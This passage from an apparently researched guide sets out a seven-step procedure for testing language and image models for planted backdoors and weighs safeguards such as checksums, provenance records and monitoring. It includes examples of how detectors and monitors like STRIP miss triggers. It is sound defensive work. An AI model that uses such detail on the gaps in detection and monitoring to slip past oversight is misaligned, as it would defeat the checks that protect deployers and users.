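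1. State the threat and the access (partly sourced). Write down who could have planted a backdoor, what they would want it to do, and whether the tester can read the weights. Reese and colleagues recommend a risk analysis and rigorous testing before a model goes into a critical system. List the exact weights, adapters and template that will be in use, and test those. The backdoored model that Tanveer's scanner rated only "suspicious" involved packaging for Ollama, a program for running models locally, although Tanveer doesn't establish that the packaging caused the miss.

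2. Replay known triggers (inference). Include fragments of each one, since part of a trigger may be enough. This is quick, so it comes before the slower searches.

3. Run searches suited to the type of model (sourced). Reese and colleagues report that a technique that works on images often fails on language, and that TrojAI's teams needed significant work to adapt to each new type. Neural Cleanse or BAN suits an image classifier, CSO-LLM a text classifier, CodeScan a model that writes code, and BAIT or Microsoft's scanner a chatbot. If there is time for two detectors, choose ones that work in different ways.

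4. Calibrate on clean models of the same family (inference, with some support). Run the same searches, with the same settings, on clean models with a similar design and similar training data, and fix the threshold before scanning the suspect. If 59 clean models produce no false alarm, the tester can be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 5%. Include some harmless fine-tuned models. One weight check in Tanveer's tests flagged a harmless fine-tuned model along with two backdoored ones. Planting known backdoors in a few copies gives a catch rate, but only for backdoors of that kind.

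5. Confirm candidate triggers on fresh inputs (partly sourced). Tao and colleagues built their ImageNet patches from 300 images and measured success on the whole test set. Fresh inputs weed out triggers that worked by luck on the first few examples. They don't weed out natural trojans, which are real weaknesses and will work again. So the tester should also try random patches or strings of the same size on the suspect, and try the candidate on clean models. A candidate that works far better than random ones, and only on the suspect, is much stronger evidence of a planted backdoor.

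6. Record what the tests did not cover (inference). "No backdoor found" is too broad. A useful record might read: "Searched for fixed strings of up to ten tokens at the start of the prompt. Did not test topics, dates, long conversations or tool use." It should also give the detector's version, its threshold, the time spent, and the results on clean models. The limits matter because a tester can overlook a real lead. When Haselhorst and colleagues ranked the texts from their sampling test, the only one connected with the Harry Potter backdoor came between "13427" and a line of arithmetic, and a tester could easily have dismissed all three as noise.

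7. Repeat after every fine-tune (inference). New training data can plant a new backdoor, and the old calibration may no longer apply to the changed model. The same goes for a new adapter or template.

### Safeguards to use beside testing

Microsoft recommends using its scanner as part of a wider defence that includes a secure development pipeline, tests that try to provoke bad behaviour, monitoring in use and governance. Reese and colleagues recommend combining careful data sourcing, checks on a model's origin, filtering during use and continuous monitoring. MITRE lists many of the same safeguards as separate mitigations. The last column of the table is inference.

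| Safeguard | MITRE entries | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksums and signatures | AML.M0014, AML.M0013 | A file that somebody changed after its developer released it | A backdoor that was already there at release |
| Scanning files for unsafe code | AML.M0016 | Malware that runs when the model loads | Poisoned weights |
| Provenance records | AML.M0023, AML.M0025 | Models and data from unknown or discredited sources | Poison that nobody has noticed in a trusted source |
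| Filtering training data | AML.M0007 | Poisoned examples, before the model learns from them | Examples that look ordinary, and later changes to the weights |
| Logging and monitoring | AML.M0024 | A trigger or harmful output during use | Harm that happens before anyone reads the log |

Checksums address a real weakness in how organisations store models. MITRE describes a 2023 study in which the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 private software registries exposed on the internet. The registries held more than 1,000 AI models, and about 70% of the registries let outsiders write to them. In another case, a researcher set up Hugging Face accounts that impersonated real organisations. Employees asked to join and uploaded their models, which the researcher could then have replaced. A checksum would expose a replaced file only if it came from a separate, trusted channel, because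 an attacker who controls the account can also replace any checksum published there.

File scanners can also miss malware. In 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found models on Hugging Face that appeared to be corrupted on purpose, so that their malware ran before the file failed to load. The site's scanner had to load a file completely to check it, so it missed them. MITRE now advises using scanners that can handle broken files.

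Provenance records lower the base rate the most. If good records make a backdoor ten times less likely before any test, they reduce the risk about as much as a clean result from the 90% scanner, and far more than one from the 30% scanner. If a dataset later turns out to contain poison, its users can also check the records to see which models were trained on it. A buyer usually can't create these records or filter the training data, but can ask for the records and treat their absence as a reason to test more thoroughly.

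Monitoring takes place while the model is in use, when inputs may contain the trigger. MITRE advises logging a model's inputs and outputs and, for agents, the intermediate steps and tool use. But a monitor designed for planted triggers may miss natural ones. STRIP, for example, mixes each incoming image with clean images and rejects the incoming image if the predicted class hardly changes. When Tao and colleagues tested it on natural patches that work on every class, it let through at least 20% of the triggered images for 17 of 20 classifiers.

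MITRE also recommends giving each agent only the permissions its task requires and having a person approve actions with serious consequences. These limits reduce the damage from a bad action even if nobody finds out whether an attacker caused it.
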